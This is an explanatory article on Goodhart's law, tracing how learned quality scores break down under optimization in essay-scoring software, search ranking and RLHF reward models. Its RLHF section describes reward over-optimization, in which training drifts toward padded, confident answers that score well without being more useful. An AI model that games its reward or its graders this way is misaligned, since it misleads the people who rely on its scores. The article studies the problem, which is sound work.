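# How quality cues lose their value once producers learn how they are weighted

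## Quality cues, weights and Goodhart's law

A quality cue is an observable feature of a piece of work that tends to go with quality but is not quality itself. Teachers, hiring committees, search engines and the companies that train language models all rely on cues such as length, number of sources cited, confident tone and neat formatting. An evaluator is a person or system that turns cues into a score or a choice. It usually combines several cues and gives each a weight, the amount by which that cue moves the score when the others stay fixed. A learned weighting is a set of weights found by fitting a formula to past work of known quality. Learned weightings often predict quality well, but they tend to get worse once producers (the writers, websites, researchers or language models whose work the evaluator scores) start turning out work that fits the weights. Economists call this pattern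 Goodhart's law.

### Why evaluators use cues

Checking quality directly is slow, expensive or impossible. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, take school tests as the standard case, where a test score stands in for how much a student has learned because nobody can observe the learning itself. The psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, pointed out that a graduate school would like to admit people who will go on to fulfilling careers, which no one can assess until about twenty years after the doctorate. Answers from language models pose the same problem on a larger scale. According to Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, human checking is expensive and noisy, while formal proof checkers such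 as Lean cover only part of mathematics.

Weak cues can predict surprisingly well when combined. Dawes had data on 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon, whom the faculty rated some years after admission. The admissions committee's original judgments correlated 0.19 with those ratings (1 would be perfect prediction, 0 none), though only 23 of the students had comparable committee scores. An equally weighted sum of test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college correlated 0.48. In all five data sets that Dawes tabulated, equal weights beat the average human judge. Dawes thought this was because experts know what to look for but are bad at adding it up. In one study, doctors' overall ratings of the severity of patients' Hodgkin's disease did not predict survival, but a regression combining the separate features those doctors had noted in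 the biopsies did.

Fitted weights do better than equal weights when there is plenty of data and the cues differ greatly in value. Equal weights did better at Oregon, where fitted weights scored only 0.38 on students outside the sample used for fitting. Dawes estimated that fitting needs 15 or 20 cases per cue to be worthwhile. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used 33 language-model graders to pick the best of many answers to each question, and found that fitted weights chose a correct answer up to 11.2 percentage points more often than a plain average did. But those weights were fitted using the correct answers to the test questions, which nobody has in practice, and accuracy fell by about 20% on average when labels covered only 1% of the data. They then built Weaver, a method that estimates each grader's reliability mainly from how often the graders agree with one another. It averaged 87.7% across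 several reasoning and mathematics tasks.

In both studies, however, nobody had adapted the work to the formula. Dawes's students had applied before anyone computed the sum, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues did not use the combined score to train the model that wrote the answers.

An invented case shows what can happen next. A question-and-answer site wants to rank new answers without reading them all. Experts once graded a few hundred old ones for it, and the formula that best fits their grades is

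score = 0.5 × length + 0.3 × citations + 0.2 × confident tone,

with each cue on a scale from 0 to 10. An answer with 5 for length, 8 for citations and 4 for tone scores 2.5 + 2.4 + 0.8 = 5.7. A thinner answer, with the same length and tone but only 3 for citations, scores 4.2. So far the formula does its job. Now the second writer makes the main point twice more and strikes out every "perhaps", which takes length and tone to 8 apiece. The score rises to 4.0 + 0.9 + 1.6 = 6.5, ahead of the better answer, and the text contains nothing new. The weight on length was right for the old answers, whose writers went on longer when they had more to say. Fitting picked up that pattern but not the reason for it.

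### Goodhart's law, then and now

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, stated the law that bears his name at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had begun trying to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. Each chose the measure of money that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) being struck that the breakdown was worst for the very measures the banks had chosen. He concluded that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He meant this as a throwaway line, based on limited observation and no theory.

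The version most people quote came two decades later, in Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper second-class degree, which distinguishes students less well as it becomes the result everyone expects.

Goodhart's older wording suits learned weightings better than Strathern's. It describes a relation between two quantities that tends to break down whenever anyone tries to steer by it, whether or not anyone cheats. A fitted weight is an observed statistical regularity of this kind, and it can lose some of its value without losing all of it. Under Strathern's wording, a measure that becomes a goal stops being good, with no allowance for partial loss.

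### Four ways a score comes apart from quality

Neither wording explains why the collapse happens. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms, which often occur together.

The regressional mechanism is the simplest. Suppose a score is true quality plus random error. Choosing the highest scores then also favors errors that raise the score, so the top answer out of a thousand is probably good but probably also overrated. If quality and error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, answers that score 4 points above the mean are, on average, only 2 points above it in true quality. This affects every inexact score. It may have affected the central banks too, since each chose the series with the best record, and the best record is partly luck.

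Selection can still be useful despite this kind of regression, because the top-scoring answer can have the highest expected quality. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results on what happens as selection becomes very strict. If exceptional quality is more common than exceptional error, stricter selection keeps raising the expected quality of the chosen answer. As huge errors become relatively more common, stricter selection first stops helping and then lowers that expected quality.

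Extremal failure occurs when high scores fall in a range where the cue no longer tracks quality as it did before. Longer answers may well be better between 100 and 600 words, but a 9,000-word answer that tops the ranking may be mostly repetition. Sometimes the formula was always a simplification, like a straight line fitted to the flat part of a curve. In other cases the relation was correct for ordinary work, but something else produces the extreme scores.

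In the causal case, the evaluator breaks the link between cue and quality by altering the work. If the site's own software appends three references to every answer, citation counts rise but accuracy does not change, and the count becomes a weaker sign of which writers did their research.

The adversarial mechanism involves someone with different aims, such as a writer who pads an answer to get the top slot. Manheim and Garrabrant connect it with Campbell's law, the psychologist Donald Campbell's claim that the more an indicator counts in social decisions, the more people will corrupt it. They also discuss the "cobra effect", named for a story about colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras for the reward.

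Selection alone can cause regressional and extremal failure, so both occur even in finished work whose authors never heard of the score. Causal failure requires an evaluator who intervenes. Only adversarial failure requires a producer who responds to the score, and that producer can also trigger the other mechanisms, for instance by padding answers to lengths absent from the data used to build the formula. Hiding the weights may therefore slow a producer who pads answers, but it doesn't prevent errors that raise scores by chance.

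### Gaming and improvement

A producer can respond to a score by improving quality or by gaming, which means raising the cue without raising the quality it stood for. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe a student who can raise a test score by studying or by copying, and a restaurant that can raise its rating by cooking better or by paying for reviews. Producers differ in gaming ability, which is how easily they can game a cue.

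Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish improvement from gaming by how a scoring rule affects average true quality. If the average is higher after people adapt to the rule than before, the rule encourages improvement; otherwise it encourages gaming. Their example is a software company that favours job applicants with many contributions to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, applicants who contribute more in order to get hired also become more skilled. If instead being skilled leads programmers to contribute more, extra contributions change the score but not the skill. The same correlation between contributions and skill can appear in past data in both cases.

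Citations on the question-and-answer site work the same way. Weighting them improves accuracy if looking up a source makes writers catch mistakes, but it only adds footnotes if careful writers just happen to cite more. The evaluator needs causal knowledge to tell which is true. Miller and colleagues prove that there is no general way to avoid this, because anyone who could reliably design rules that encourage improvement could use the same procedure to discover causal structure. A rule based on a mere symptom of quality can still encourage improvement if raising quality along with the symptom is easier than faking the symptom alone, so dropping every such cue doesn't solve the problem either.

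Later work has not solved the problem of separating gaming from improvement. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) observes that methods for doing so usually depend on domain knowledge that evaluators often lack. The distinction also depends on whose judgment counts, since, as Miller and colleagues concede, "gaming" normally refers to behavior that the system's operator dislikes.

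### How producers come to fit the weights

Producers learn the weights most openly when the evaluator publishes them. A teacher who announces that homework counts for 40% of the grade and the exam for 60% has good reason to do so, since students can hardly work towards a standard they do not know.

Evaluators can keep the weights secret, but insiders sometimes leak them, and anyone who watches enough decisions can work out what tends to win. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that, for this reason, researchers generally do not regard secrecy as a robust defence. Secrecy also gives an advantage to people who know how the system works.

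Producers can learn what scores well by trial and error, without inside information. On the invented site, a writer could submit one answer, then three variants of it, each with a single cue raised by one point. The score would rise by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the writer would learn the whole formula from four submissions. The search takes longer if the evaluator returns only "accept" or "reject". But a producer can improve without knowing the formula, by keeping whichever version did better and varying that one next.

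Training by gradient automates this. A language model holds its behaviour in a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training the model generates an answer, the evaluator scores it, and a program works out which small changes to the parameters would have made that answer more likely. For the simplest algorithms the rule is

change in parameters ∝ (how good the answer was) × (direction that makes the answer more likely),

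where "how good" usually means better or worse than the model's average. A good answer becomes slightly more probable and a bad one slightly less. If padded answers score a little above the average, each round of training makes padding a little more common, and there may be many thousands of rounds. The model needs no description of the weights and no wish to exploit them. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reads the research on this point the same way: the gap between score and quality widens with optimization pressure (how hard and how long the search for higher-scoring work goes on), and it is a property of the score, whatever the optimizer intends. Such training fits awkwardly into Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, because the model responds to the score as an adversary would but need not have any rival goal.

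### Training on human feedback

The best-known training of this sort is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the first ChatGPT. Lambert (2025) describes three steps in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences, typically by showing people two answers to the same question and asking which is better. They fit a second model, called a reward model, to these choices; it takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, they train the language model by gradient to produce answers that get high numbers from the reward model.

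Developers usually fit the reward model with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two options with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that chance to about 73%. Only differences count, so adding ten to every reward would change nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and the result as a proxy rather than an absolute measuring device.

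A reward model is similar to the invented site's formula. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment that shares its title with Lambert's book, describes the case where the reward is linear in features of the answer. In that case, the reward model is a weighted sum whose weights come from people's choices. Reward models in use are language models with a small linear layer on top. They also add up weighted features, but training produces these features inside the model, and nobody has a list of which ones represent length or confidence.

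Lambert calls the usual failure over-optimization, in which the reward keeps rising while real usefulness levels off and then falls. Unlike an overfitted model, which memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones, an over-optimized model earns higher rewards on new questions too. But the reward measures usefulness imperfectly, so the result can be long, confident answers that are no more helpful than before. Developers commonly limit the damage by subtracting a penalty from the reward when the model drifts too far from a frozen earlier copy, though Lambert does not think RLHF can ever be entirely free of the problem.

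Because human preferences cost money to collect, developers also use model judges, which are language models that grade or compare answers by following written instructions. A judge needs only a prompt, not separate training on preference data. One influential prompt, from the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, includes an instruction not to let the length or order of the answers affect the verdict. Lambert finds that judges tend to do somewhat worse than dedicated reward models on tests designed for reward models. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that both have high false-positive rates, meaning that they accept a large share of wrong answers. When a judge's verdict serves as the reward, a wrong answer that the judge accepts gets the same reward as a right one, and training makes both more likely.

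## Essay-scoring software and writers who knew its features

Software that grades student essays is one of the oldest and simplest uses of a learned weighting. Its inventor, Ellis Page, separated what a grader cares about, such as apt word choice, from what a 1960s computer could count, such as the share of words missing from a list of common ones. He called the first a "trin" and the second, which is a quality cue, a "prox". Les Perelman, a former director of writing programs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is the best-known critic of such software. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) argues that most scoring programs still do little more than add up weighted proxes. His main target has been e-rater, which belongs to the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the organization that runs the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate schools.

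### How e-rater computes a score

ETS has used e-rater since 1999. The first version drew on more than 60 features and used regression to select the ones that best predicted human grades. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a second version with ten features. Four are error rates for grammar, usage, mechanics (such as typing errors) and style. An organization feature compares the essay with a five-paragraph template of an introduction, three supported points and a conclusion. A development feature measures the average length of those parts. Two features measure vocabulary by the rarity and length of the words, and two more compare the essay's words with those in graded essays on the same question.

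The program puts the features on a common scale and adds them up:

score = a + b × (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀).

Each z is how many standard deviations the essay is above or below average on one feature, and each w is that feature's weight. The constants a and b give the machine's scores the same average and spread as one human grader's, on a scale from 1 to 6. ETS can find the weights by regression on human-graded essays or let experts choose them. Attali and Burstein found that scores from one set of weights, averaged over ten testing programs, agreed with human graders about as well as scores from weights fitted to each program. Dawes's results with equal weights are consistent with this finding.

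Length affects several of the ten features, though it is not one of them. Organization and development, which generally had the largest weights, both tend to rise as an essay gets longer. *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, an earlier chapter by Perelman, reports that two ETS researchers found them so closely tied to word count that the count could replace both. The error rates also slightly favor long essays, because the program adds one to each error count before dividing by the number of words. A flawless 200-word essay therefore gets a rate of 1 in 200, and a flawless 500-word essay gets 1 in 500. The two features that come closest to measuring content compare an essay's words with those in other answers to the same question. Together they made up about 15% of the total weight on average.

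### Agreement with human graders

The usual argument for such software was that its scores agreed with those of human graders. In Attali and Burstein's data on more than 25,000 essays, e-rater agreed with a second human grader at least as well as the first human grader did in every testing program, except on one task from a business-school admissions test. E-rater was also more consistent than a single human grader. Almost 2,000 school students had written on two different questions, and the scores for their two essays correlated 0.59 when graded by e-rater and 0.58 when two human graders' scores were averaged.

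Attali and Burstein thought that agreement with human graders was not enough to make a program valid. They pointed out that a program that only counted words would agree with human graders almost as well as the graders agree with one another, yet would clearly not be valid. Perelman's chapter suggests that the link between length and grades is largely due to the time limit. Length accounts for 40–60% of the variation in grades when students have 25 minutes, about 20% when they have an hour, and 10% or less when they have 72 hours. People who write well also tend to write fast, so when time is short, the longer essay is usually the better one.

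A stronger check is to compare scores with other evidence of writing ability. *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014), a collection of research summaries from ETS, includes a study of about 1,700 prospective graduate students who wrote GRE essays and submitted samples of their coursework. Trained readers' grades on the coursework correlated 0.31 with one human grader's scores on the test essays and 0.24 with e-rater's. The correlation was 0.33 when the human grader's scores were combined with e-rater's, and 0.38 when they were combined with a second human grader's instead. With nobody in the study trying to fool it, e-rater measured something real about writing ability, though less well than a human grader did.

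### The 2001 challenge

For *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001), the same team then invited writing experts to trick the program into giving scores that were too high or too low. The 27 participants included undergraduates, graduate students, linguistics professors and ETS's own specialists in writing assessment. The researchers told them about the program's general approach to scoring, its specific techniques and the particular cue words it looked for. They asked each participant to write two essays on each of two GRE questions, one that would score higher than it deserved and one that would score lower, and to explain why they expected this.

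The writers produced 63 essays. Two trained readers graded each one, knowing the study's general aim but not what any writer had intended. The readers' scores were within a point of each other 92% of the time, while e-rater's score was within a point of a reader's only about 65% of the time. In the study of 1,700 students, those figures were 99% and 93%. The readers' scores still correlated at 0.82, almost as strongly as on ordinary essays, but e-rater's correlated at only 0.42 with one reader's and 0.37 with the other's.

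The writers were much better at raising scores than at lowering them. Of the 30 essays they expected to score too high, 26 did, 20 of them by at least a point and three by three points or more. Of the 24 they expected to score too low, 10 did, none by more than two points. They made no prediction for the other nine. The researchers counted a gap of half a point as a success, so luck probably explains some of these results. Although 10 out of 24 is no better than guessing, 26 out of 30 is far better.

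Writing a few paragraphs and pasting them in again several times was the crudest trick and among the most effective. Repeating a single paragraph with a new first sentence, a few different key words and the remaining sentences in another order also worked well. Writers could ramble, reason badly or miss the point and still score well, as long as they used relevant words and complex sentences. *Machine Scoring Fails the Test* (2013), from the National Council of Teachers of English, which opposes machine scoring, gives further examples from the study. Some essays got the top score by reusing phrases from the question and agreeing with it, although the task was to analyze it. Others got scores that were too low because of their subtle transitions and frequent literary allusions.

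ETS responded by adding filters. *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014), a later summary of the study, reports that newer versions flag this kind of repetition and send the essay to human graders without a machine score. ETS also limited the machine score's role. Wendler and Bridgeman describe a GRE rule under which e-rater is used only to check a human grader's score. If the two scores disagree, another person reads the essay, and the final grade comes from the human scores alone.

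By 2020 ETS's website, as quoted by Perelman, gave a different rule in which the final grade was the average of the human and e-rater scores if the two closely agreed. Gaming that pushes the scores far apart brings in a second human grader, but gaming that lifts the machine score only a little above the human one can still raise the grade.

### Perelman's nonsense generator

In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates, Louis Sobel and Damien Jiang of MIT and Milo Beckman of Harvard, wrote a program that generates meaningless essays. They called it BABEL, the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, and based it largely on Attali and Burstein's published account of e-rater. They met once a week and finished it in four weeks. The user types in one to three keywords, and BABEL fills sentence patterns with long, rare words. One sentence from an essay that received the top score ends "student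 is both inquisitive and tranquil".

Perelman paid for Score It Now, an ETS practice site that used e-rater to score answers to two GRE questions, and submitted 19 pairs of BABEL essays. All 38 essays scored between 4 and 6, and 16 got a 6. BABEL's essays usually ran to about 500 words, but Perelman made longer ones by generating two from the same keywords and shuffling their paragraphs together. Of the 16 essays with top scores, 14 had between 950 and 999 words. This only suggests that length made the difference, because Perelman doesn't report how long the other 22 were. BABEL essays also got high scores from the three other scoring programs the team could access. On the real GRE, a human grader would also have read the essays.

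### The ETS detector

ETS built a detector for BABEL essays. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays on 100 questions from three high-stakes tests. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5 and flagged none. A 2016 version, with new features for coherence and grammar, gave many more 3s on three of the five writing tasks, but its scores were still far higher than the essays deserved.

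For comparison, they chose about 97,000 essays by real candidates with e-rater scores similar to those of the BABEL essays. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on 80% of the combined set, using only the features e-rater already computed. On the remaining 20%, it flagged all 21,851 BABEL essays and none of the 19,409 real ones.

The features that earned BABEL's nonsense essays high scores also allowed a classifier to identify them perfectly. BABEL used such rare words that its values on the vocabulary feature did not overlap with the students' at all. The scoring formula was a weighted sum with no upper limit, so it kept adding points for rarer words, whereas the classifier could learn that no student writes that way. Manheim and Garrabrant would call the inflated scores an extremal failure.

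Cahill and colleagues also ran the classifier on 434,656 other essays from real tests. It flagged 90, or about one in 5,000 (the figure of 90 is from their table; their abstract says 76). Human graders had given all but one of these a score of 1 or less or marked them unscorable, and a flag would only send an essay to another human grader, so false alarms would do little harm.

But the perfect result applies only to the output of a single program. Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that essays mixing some nonsense with sensible text might be harder to catch. They also tried a more general measure, the average similarity in meaning between all pairs of content words in an essay. BABEL essays scored lower in all five tasks. But in a task that asked candidates to compare two sources, many real essays scored just as low, so any cutoff would have missed nonsense or flagged genuine work.

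### Coached students and the good-faith defense

Perelman (2020) called the detector "a solution in search of a problem". BABEL's developers built it only to show what e-rater ignored, and students cannot run it in an examination room. They can still memorize rare words and practice inflating their sentences, and Perelman says that test-preparation companies already teach them to. A detector that looks for BABEL's extreme vocabulary would almost certainly miss such essays. Perelman also noted that the 2016 version of e-rater still gave a 5 to most BABEL essays on two of the tasks.

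Defenders of e-rater can reply that it only has to grade people who are honestly trying to write well. Cahill and colleagues agree with Perelman that no student is likely to write like BABEL, and flags on real essays are rare, which supports them. They also cite a 2014 study by Bejar and others at ETS, who replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of the scores did not change. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay.

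The best evidence that ordinary candidates affect scores in this way comes from ETS's own data. Wendler and Bridgeman report that e-rater scored essays from mainland China more than half a standard deviation higher than human graders did. ETS researchers found no such gap for other Asian countries, or for Taiwan, where people speak the same language. They suggested that coaching schools in mainland China might be responsible, since these have students memorize long passages to reproduce in the test. A human grader may notice that such a passage is slightly off topic, while e-rater scores it as well-organized, grammatical prose. Other ETS research found that e-rater deducted too little for grammatical errors and scored long essays too highly, which could explain part of the gap, though neither fault obviously explains why Taiwan should be different.

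These students may well have been acting in good faith. They learned what their teachers told them would help, just as students do for human graders. Perelman recalls a batch of placement essays at Brooklyn College, described in 1983, in which student after student had used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph by paragraph, and the readers noticed at once. The point that students write in good faith is therefore a reply to the objection based on BABEL, but not to the one based on coaching, because coached students need not intend to cheat. It is less clear how much coaching raises e-rater scores, because Perelman offers no trial comparing coached students with others, and the Chinese gap is only indirect evidence.

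### Scorers built on language models

Many newer scorers use no hand-built features. Developers instead train a neural network on graded essays, often starting with a language model that has already learned from large amounts of text. This improved agreement with human graders but did not at first make the scorers much harder to fool. *Calling Out Bluff* (Singla, Bhatia and colleagues, 2020) tested five scorers, most of them neural, on essays altered by up to 25%, for instance by adding song lyrics or unrelated lines from Wikipedia. On a ten-point scale, human graders took off 3 or 4 points on average. The programs took off 2 at most, and for some alterations they raised the score by as much as a point.

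The trick of repeating paragraphs still worked in 2025 on a scorer trained this way. Ravindran and Choi (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*, both of them at ETS, trained DeBERTa, a small language model by current standards, on 15,528 graded school essays. It agreed closely with human graders (0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They then altered essays it had not seen before:

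| Change to the essay | Average change in score (scale 1–6) |
|---|---|
| Repeat the whole essay once | +0.93 |
| Repeat it twice | +1.28 |
| Add ten words typical of high-scoring essays | −0.09 |
| Add a paragraph of impressive but empty prose | −0.05 |
| Shuffle the passages of the essay | −0.06 |
| Shuffle all the words | −2.10 |

Nearly 80% of essays gained at least one point from a single repetition. Fancy vocabulary no longer raised scores when it was out of place. Ravindran and Choi note that simple software could easily detect copied text, and e-rater has flagged it for years. The result matters more as a sign that the model had learned from the human grades to associate length with quality, as the earlier formulas did. Developers who train language models on human preferences face the same problem with long answers.

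At least one current scorer lacks this weakness. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) reports tests of another scorer based on a language model, which grades written answers about how to handle practical situations. Padding an answer with meaningless text did not raise the score, and duplicating text generally lowered it. Longer words and more complex sentences made little or no difference. As in Ravindran and Choi's study, the researchers altered the answers by fixed rules. That is an easier test for a scorer than the one in 2001, when ETS's writers had a description of the scorer and could invent tricks to suit it.

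General-purpose chat models that grade from written instructions seem to have no consistent bias towards length. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) compares how strongly human and machine scores correlate with word count. On one set of essays, the correlation was 0.71 for human graders and clearly weaker for the model. On another, it was 0.18 for human graders and 0.33 for the model. The models differed from human graders mainly in grading more strictly. These correlations come from finished essays, so they do not show how much a student would gain by padding one.

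Students may no longer gain much by adding ornate words, but they can still lose marks for sounding casual or foreign when some language models grade their essays. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that two open models, one from the Llama family and one from the Qwen family, gave essays with informal language or non-native phrasing lower scores than human graders did.

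## Search ranking, from keyword stuffing to pages written for AI answers

A search engine scores the same websites for years, whereas an essay scorer sees most candidates once or twice. Search results are also public, so a site's owner can change a page, see whether it moved up and try again. A high position brings visitors and money, and search engine optimization (SEO) is the trade of helping owners reach one. Some SEO work improves pages, for example by making their titles clearer or helping them load faster. The rest is gaming the rankings, which search companies call web spam.

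### Words on the page

Early web search engines relied mostly on the words in a page, ranking pages higher if they used the searcher's words often or in prominent places. This worked well while authors wrote only for readers, but site owners soon began repeating words to rank higher, a trick known as keyword stuffing. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) describes pornography sites that added thousands of unrelated keywords to their home pages, in colors that made the text invisible, to catch people searching for something else. Engines also gave extra weight to words in a site's name, so spammers used thousands of names like "buy-canon-rebel-300d-lens-case", all leading to the same machine.

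One remedy was to change the shape of the formula. BM25, a ranking function from the 1990s that is still in wide use, gives less credit for each further repetition of a word. For a page of average length, with a common setting, the credit for a word that appears n times is proportional to

2.2n / (n + 1.2).

A word gets a credit of 1 if it appears once, about 1.96 if it appears ten times, and about 2.17 if it appears a hundred times. The credit never reaches 2.2, whereas e-rater's weighted sum had no ceiling. But a ceiling on each word doesn't limit the credit a page can get by including thousands of different words once each. Search engines need rules against that practice, and Google still bans keyword stuffing and hidden text, including white text on a white background.

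### PageRank and link farms

Links looked harder to fake, because they come from other people's pages. Sergey Brin and Larry Page, who founded Google in 1998, built their ranking method, PageRank, on the idea that a link is a recommendation, much as a citation is in a scholarly paper. A recommendation counts for more if it comes from a page that is itself well recommended, and for less if that page recommends many others. In the notation of Gyöngyi and colleagues, the score of page p is

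r(p) = α × Σ r(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α)/N.

The sum runs over every page q that links to p, and ω(q) is the number of links on page q. N is the number of pages on the web. The constant α, usually 0.85, sets how much of the score comes from links, and all pages share the rest equally. Because each score depends on other scores, a program starts with a guess and applies the formula repeatedly until the scores settle.

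An invented web has four pages. Page A links to B and C, which both link back to A. Page D links to A, but no page links to D. The owner of D then creates four new pages that do nothing but link to D. Finally, the owner replaces D's link to A with links to the four new pages. In the table, each score is multiplied by N, the number of pages, so the average page always scores 1.

| Page | Original web | Four link pages added | D links back to them |
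|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.92 | 3.48 | 1.46 |
| B and C (each) | 0.97 | 1.63 | 0.77 |
| D (the target) | 0.15 | 0.66 | 2.38 |
| Link pages (each) | – | 0.15 | 0.66 |

Every page gets 0.15 on this scale without any links. Each new page passes 85% of that, or 0.1275, to D, so four of them raise D's score from 0.15 to 0.66. At first, most of the benefit goes to A. Once D links back to the new pages, the score circulates within the group and D becomes the top page, although no page outside its owner's control has linked to it.

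This is a link farm. Four extra pages would give D the same score, 2.38 times the average, on a web of any size. That is low on the real web, where popular pages score thousands of times the average. But by the same formula, an isolated farm of this design would reach a thousand times the average with about 2,200 pages, which a program can generate in minutes.

Gyöngyi and colleagues found evidence that PageRank was less resistant to spam than people originally thought. They say people had considered it highly resistant because a local change in links barely affects scores across the whole web. They took 31 million sites that the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003, sorted them by PageRank into 20 bands, each with 5% of the total score, and checked 50 sites from each band by hand. Spam made up almost 20% of the usable sites sampled from the second-highest band, which contained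 only 665 sites, and half of those sampled from the ninth and tenth bands.

### TrustRank and Penguin

Link farms are possible because PageRank gives every page a fixed share. TrustRank, the alternative that Gyöngyi and colleagues proposed, gives that share only to a small set of sites that a person has checked. Trust then flows along links by the same formula, on the assumption that good pages seldom link to bad ones. If A were the only checked page in the example, D and its four link pages would all score zero, because no link leads to them from A, B or C.

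To choose the checked sites, Gyöngyi and colleagues first looked for sites from which many others could be reached, but the top of this list was full of spam. Some spammers had copied an entire web directory, either to attract links or to score well on a different measure that rewards pages for linking to good ones. The researchers therefore dropped every site missing from the major directories, examined 1,250 of the rest and kept 178, each run by an identifiable institution or company. With trust flowing from these 178 sites, the top five bands contained virtually no spam.

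Gyöngyi did the rating. The team acknowledged the risk of bias but said they could not find an outside expert with the time. A bigger limitation is that the spammers of 2003 had built their farms to beat PageRank, and nobody had yet tried to beat TrustRank, just as nobody had tried to beat Dawes's admissions formula. The paper describes two ways spammers could do it. They can post links on respectable message boards, or set up a "honey pot", a page that has useful material, such as copies of software manuals, along with hidden links to spam. When good sites link to the manuals, their trust flows on to the spam. In 2005 Google and other search companies introduced a "nofollow" tag that lets a message board mark its visitors' links as carrying no recommendation.

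Google's best-known response to link spam was the Penguin update of April 2012, which demoted sites that stuffed keywords or took part in link schemes. Google estimated that it would noticeably affect about 3% of searches in English. But site owners don't control who links to them, so a rival could try to get a competitor penalized by buying bad links to its site. Later that year Google gave owners a tool for disowning links. In 2016 it changed Penguin to discount spam links instead of demoting the sites they point to, which removed most of the reward for buying links and most of the risk that a rival's purchases would hurt a site.

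Gaming was still hard to tell from improvement. Two companies that link to each other may be partners with good reason to do so, or may only be trying to raise each other's rankings, and the links look the same in both cases. Google defines link spam by its purpose, as links made primarily to manipulate rankings. It allows paid advertising links if the page labels them so that they carry no ranking credit.

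### Content farms and Panda

By 2010, websites could also rank well by publishing large amounts of passable text. Companies known as content farms commissioned cheap articles on whatever people were searching for. The most prominent, Demand Media, used software to predict which topics would earn advertising money and paid freelancers a few dollars to write each article. Many of these articles were nearly useless, even though they were original, on topic and often grammatically correct.

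Google responded with the Panda update of February 2011, which learned its weighting of quality cues from human ratings. Two Google engineers, Amit Singhal and Matt Cutts, told *Wired* that the company had sent pages to outside raters and asked questions such as whether they would give the site their credit card details, or give their children medicine it recommended. The engineers then looked for measurable features that distinguished the sites people trusted from those they didn't. Google said the change noticeably affected 11.8% of searches in the United States.

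That May, Singhal published 23 questions for owners to ask about their own sites, but withheld the ranking features so that people could not game them. An owner who knew the features could have worked on those alone, but satisfying the questions required improving the site, or at least making it look better to a careful person.

### Borrowed reputations

Google generally assumes that a page is about as good as the rest of its site. This is sensible for new pages, which have no record of their own, but it also means that a casino's advertising may rank higher on a hospital charity's site than on the casino's own. A site that Google trusts is therefore an asset that its owner can sell or rent.

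Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) announced changes meant to show fewer pages that seem made to attract clicks, along with three new spam policies. One covers expired domains that people buy for their reputation; Google gives the example of casino content on a former elementary school's site. Another covers material that outsiders place on an established site mainly to benefit from its reputation. The third, on "scaled content abuse", covers large numbers of pages that exist to attract search traffic and add little for readers, whether freelancers at content farms or generative AI produced them.

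Google usually enforces its rule on third-party material with a manual penalty. Since August 2026, in the European Economic Area, it may instead rank that part of the site separately from the rest. The material then gets no benefit from the host site's reputation, but a good article can still rank well, whereas a penalty would demote it regardless of quality.

### The 2024 leak

In May 2024 Rand Fishkin, an SEO veteran, and Mike King, who runs a marketing agency, published analyses of about 2,500 pages of Google's internal documentation that had been publicly accessible on the code-hosting site GitHub, apparently by accident. The documentation described more than 14,000 attributes, including a measure called "siteAuthority" and several counts of clicks, one of them for the last result on which a searcher stayed longest. Google's representatives had for years played down the use of clicks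 and of any overall authority score. Google confirmed that the documents were real but warned against drawing conclusions from information that might be outdated or incomplete.

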